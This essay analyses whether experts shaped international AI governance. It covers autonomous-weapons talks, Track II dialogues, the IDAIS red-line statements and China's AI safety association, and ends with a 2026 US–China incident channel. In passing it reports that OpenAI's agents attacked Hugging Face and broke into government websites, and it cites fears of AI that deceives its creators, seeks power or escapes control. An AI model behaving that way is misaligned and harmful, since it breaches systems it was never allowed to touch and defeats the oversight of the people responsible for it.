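Military interest explains more. Governments reached consensus in 1995 on banning lasers designed to blind people, but armies had hardly begun to use them and lost little by giving them up. Autonomy has an obvious military use, because a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need a radio link to its pilot, which an enemy can jam. The states most opposed to binding rules are among those developing such weapons.

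Ukraine doesn't quite fit this pattern. It depends on drones more than almost any other country, yet the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) reports that it supported, or was at least open to, a new protocol. Perhaps its government expected tighter rules to hurt Russia more than Ukraine. It may also have known that Russia would block the protocol, in which case supporting it had no downside.

The Geneva talks give some support to the view that framing decides who counts as an expert. Before the conference, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, warned that machines may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Her argument was about the laws of war, and AI researchers' fears about losing control of advanced systems had no comparable place in the talks. But the lawyers and humanitarian groups didn't get a treaty either, even though they had all the standing the forum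 could give them.

Over thirteen years, campaigners against autonomous weapons gained access to negotiators, an agenda item and some wording, but no major military power has visibly given up an autonomous weapon as a result.

### How Track II dialogues are meant to work

Experts in a Track II dialogue attend as individuals and usually agree not to quote one another in public. They can explore a compromise without committing their governments, and then describe the discussion to officials at home. When serving officials join in a private capacity, diplomats call the dialogue "Track 1.5". Most organisers take the Pugwash meetings on missile defence as their model.

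Suppose a Chinese official wants a hotline for AI accidents but fears that Washington would reject the idea and publicize the rejection. A professor from Beijing can raise it privately with an American professor who used to work at the White House. If the American's former colleagues there like the idea, the official can propose it formally. If they don't, the official can drop it, and the Chinese government will not have made a proposal for Washington to reject.

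The talks work this way only if the participants have access to their own governments, and the people with the best access are often those whom a government trusts to stay close to its views. A Chinese participant who repeats Beijing's position may be a useful messenger, but is not an example of an expert changing what a state wants. The secrecy that lets people speak frankly also makes any influence hard to prove. An official who adopts an idea from such a meeting has little reason to say where it came from.

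### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are easier to study because the participants publish joint statements. The main conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Tsinghua University scientist Ya-Qin Zhang, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award. The participants met in Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the participants' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

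Participants in the IDAIS meeting in Oxford called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. The Beijing statement was more specific, and set out red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asked states for emergency preparedness, independent research on verification and a "safety assurance framework". Under that framework, developers would have to show their own governments that a system won't cross the red lines.

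According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice proposals would let states enforce global standards by requiring companies to meet them before selling in their markets. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records that the Shanghai meeting focused on AI systems that don't share their makers' aims, and that participants again urged countries to cooperate.

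There are some signs that Chinese officials have taken up experts' concerns about AI. The official account of a Communist Party Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked for much the same measures so that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026).

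This resembles the Venice statement, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese law uses the same sequence of monitoring, warning and response for floods and epidemics. Ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021, two years before the Oxford meeting, also called for keeping AI under human control. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the advisory body behind those norms and later signed two of the dialogues' first three statements. The wording may have come from Chinese experts working at home, and the international meetings may mainly have given it prestige.

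### How Chinese experts built a safety association

In February 2025 a group of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains how they did it, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Singer also convenes Track II dialogues, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so he has some reason to think well of what such talks achieve.

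The people involved already had standing with the government. Xi had written Yao a public letter of praise, and Xue advised the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying had been a deputy foreign minister and led a Tsinghua centre that held long-running talks on AI and security with American think tanks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had sat on the UN's AI advisory body.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, and Chinese experts could then ask for one of their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders included "an AI safety supervision and regulation system" among their goals for the following years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute,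 and some put up websites on which they claimed the role.

The final design was an association that links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its founders launched it at the Paris summit, and its main purpose seems to be representing China abroad. Its name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

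The founding document calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human existence. The red lines had appeared eleven months earlier in the Beijing statement, and Yao and Xue were connected with both texts. The experts' idea had reached a body with government backing, but it had not entered a law or a treaty.

Several things limit the association's influence at home. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. It does not test models, although some of its members do. Nobody outside knew which ministry supported it. Most importantly, Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably backed it to take part in international discussions, while treating AI mainly as a source of economic growth. The experts had succeeded by offering the government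 something that required very little of it.

There is some evidence of a wider effect. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments similar to those Western companies had made in Seoul. An industry alliance guided by a ministry organised the commitments. Singer and colleagues count this as a victory for the safety experts but leave open whether the alliance could change government policy.

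Results since then have been mixed. Xi attended the annual AI conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026 and spoke about human control. But the chair's statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) lists innovation first among its conclusions, as "the core driving force behind AI development", followed by spreading AI through industry and encouraging open-source models. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, found only limited signs that Beijing was taking large-scale threats more seriously. Chinese companies must pass official tests before releasing most new public models, but the rules mainly concern political content, child safety and social stability. Chinese policymakers also seem to think that AI systems are a long way from improving themselves faster than people can follow.

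This is a little more influence than Kalish's thesis suggests. The experts have changed what Chinese leaders are willing to say about AI, but there is less evidence that they have changed the rules Chinese developers must follow.

### Company insiders

People inside AI companies approach governments from a different position, because they know the systems and also profit from them. In July 2026 company insiders published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Dario Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". The letter's clearest effect was on companies, whether the insiders gave the executives a phrase and perhaps an argument or simply named what everyone in the industry was already discussing.

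On 23 September 2026, two chief executives, Altman and Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council and warned it about the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. Few experts get better access. The briefing did not put AI on the Council's agenda, because the Council had first met on the subject in July 2023, when Zeng, an academic, and Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed it.

Whether executives speak as experts depends partly on the question. Diplomats have good reason to listen when Altman and Amodei describe what their unreleased models can do, since few outsiders have seen those models. But both men have billions of dollars at stake in how states respond, so diplomats should treat their policy recommendations like those of any other industry.

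Amodei's essay shows how closely the two roles can mix. He asked American laboratories to slow down, which could cost his company money. He also wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead. To do this, he proposed limiting China's access to advanced chips and acting against "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. These measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei may sincerely believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but the evidence isn't enough to distinguish that motive from commercial interest.

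Xiao Qian is a deputy dean at a Tsinghua institute that had taken part in informal talks with Americans that month. She said Amodei's essay disappointed her colleagues because it made the space for cooperation seem narrower than they had expected, according to an Arabic version of a Financial Times article in Al Bayan (2026). *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an unnamed expert who called Amodei's motives mainly commercial. Amodei's access to American politics may therefore have made the private talks between scientists harder.

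Employees who ask their own company to slow down are closer to the company scientists Haas admired, who stood by their findings even when this went against their employers' interests. These employees may still own shares, but they have less power over the outcome and more to lose by speaking. It would help to know how many would repeat their warnings to a parliament without the company's permission.

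The briefing has had no visible effect on American policy. On 19 November President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The United States can also veto any Security Council resolution that would turn such a briefing into binding rules.

### The US–China agreement of September 2026

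Two days after the briefing, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the agreement in similar terms but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and claimed that both leaders had agreed to the change (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The next exchange was due by November.

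The idea of a channel can't have come from the Security Council briefing, because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had announced an American proposal for a notification system three days earlier, on 20 September (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Earlier proposals by experts are more plausible sources, but each part of what the governments have agreed could also have come from elsewhere.

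| What the governments agreed | Closest earlier expert proposal | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| **A channel for AI incidents**, September 2026 | Incident reporting and contingency plans, Venice, 2024 | Cold War and military hotlines; the hacks by OpenAI's agents |
| **A regular AI dialogue**, September 2026 | Talks between Fu Ying's centre and American think tanks | An official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva, May 2024 |
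| **Humans involved in military decisions**, November 2026 | "Meaningful human control", 2013 | A US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 |

In Venice, the scientists wanted safety authorities to report incidents as part of a system with red lines, audits and penalties. The two governments set up a channel to tell each other when something goes wrong. They left out the scientists' demand that developers prove their systems safe, and nothing in the agreement would slow down a company in either country.

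The closer model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Thomas Schelling, one of the experts in Adler's history of arms control, had helped promote the idea before the crisis. If American officials copied the hotline, they were using an expert proposal that had long since become part of ordinary diplomacy. This would be institutionalisation in Haas's sense, but AI safety researchers could take little credit for it.

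Events explain the timing better than scientists' statements do. Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May, and China announced that they had agreed on one, but no official talks followed. Then in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also broken into government websites. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if a company's agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it would be unclear how one government could convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. Both governments would want a direct telephone line for such an incident, regardless of their views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

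Both governments also had reasons unconnected with AI risk. They wanted to preserve a truce in their trade war, and a dialogue gave their leaders something to announce. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks.

The private talks could still have contributed. Chinese think tanks and technology companies met American counterparts in the weeks before the summit. Participants told the Financial Times that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping control, and that the race between the two countries made rules harder to agree on. These meetings may have assured officials that the other side would take a proposal seriously. But so far the public record contains no notes or testimony showing that the channel was discussed there before 20 September, and no evidence that an official's reasoning changed afterwards. The experts may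 have made the channel easier to accept, but the hacks were probably the main reason governments wanted it when they did.

### What has happened since

American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. This military channel was separate from the AI channel. A week later, Bessent said the AI channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Safety researchers have worked on such tests for years, so their knowledge could be most useful in this part of the dialogue.

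Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In his published remarks, Xi spoke more vaguely of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

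Hours after Bessent's interview, the conference in Geneva ended without the binding mandate on autonomous weapons that American diplomats had opposed. The administration was willing to endorse human involvement as a principle, but not to accept a treaty that might bind it to that principle. The word "major" also matters, because many of the weapons under discussion in Geneva are small drones that attack a single vehicle or person.

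The channel's effect will depend on details that were still unsettled before the Shenzhen meeting. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The companies' role is also unsettled. OpenAI took a week to establish that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a government can't warn another about an incident that a company hasn't yet recognised or reported.

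Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023. A channel that closes during political disputes would be hard to use just when a mistaken accusation is most dangerous. The first clear sign that a government had changed its behaviour would be if it notified the other about an incident it could have kept quiet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least state what each side must report.
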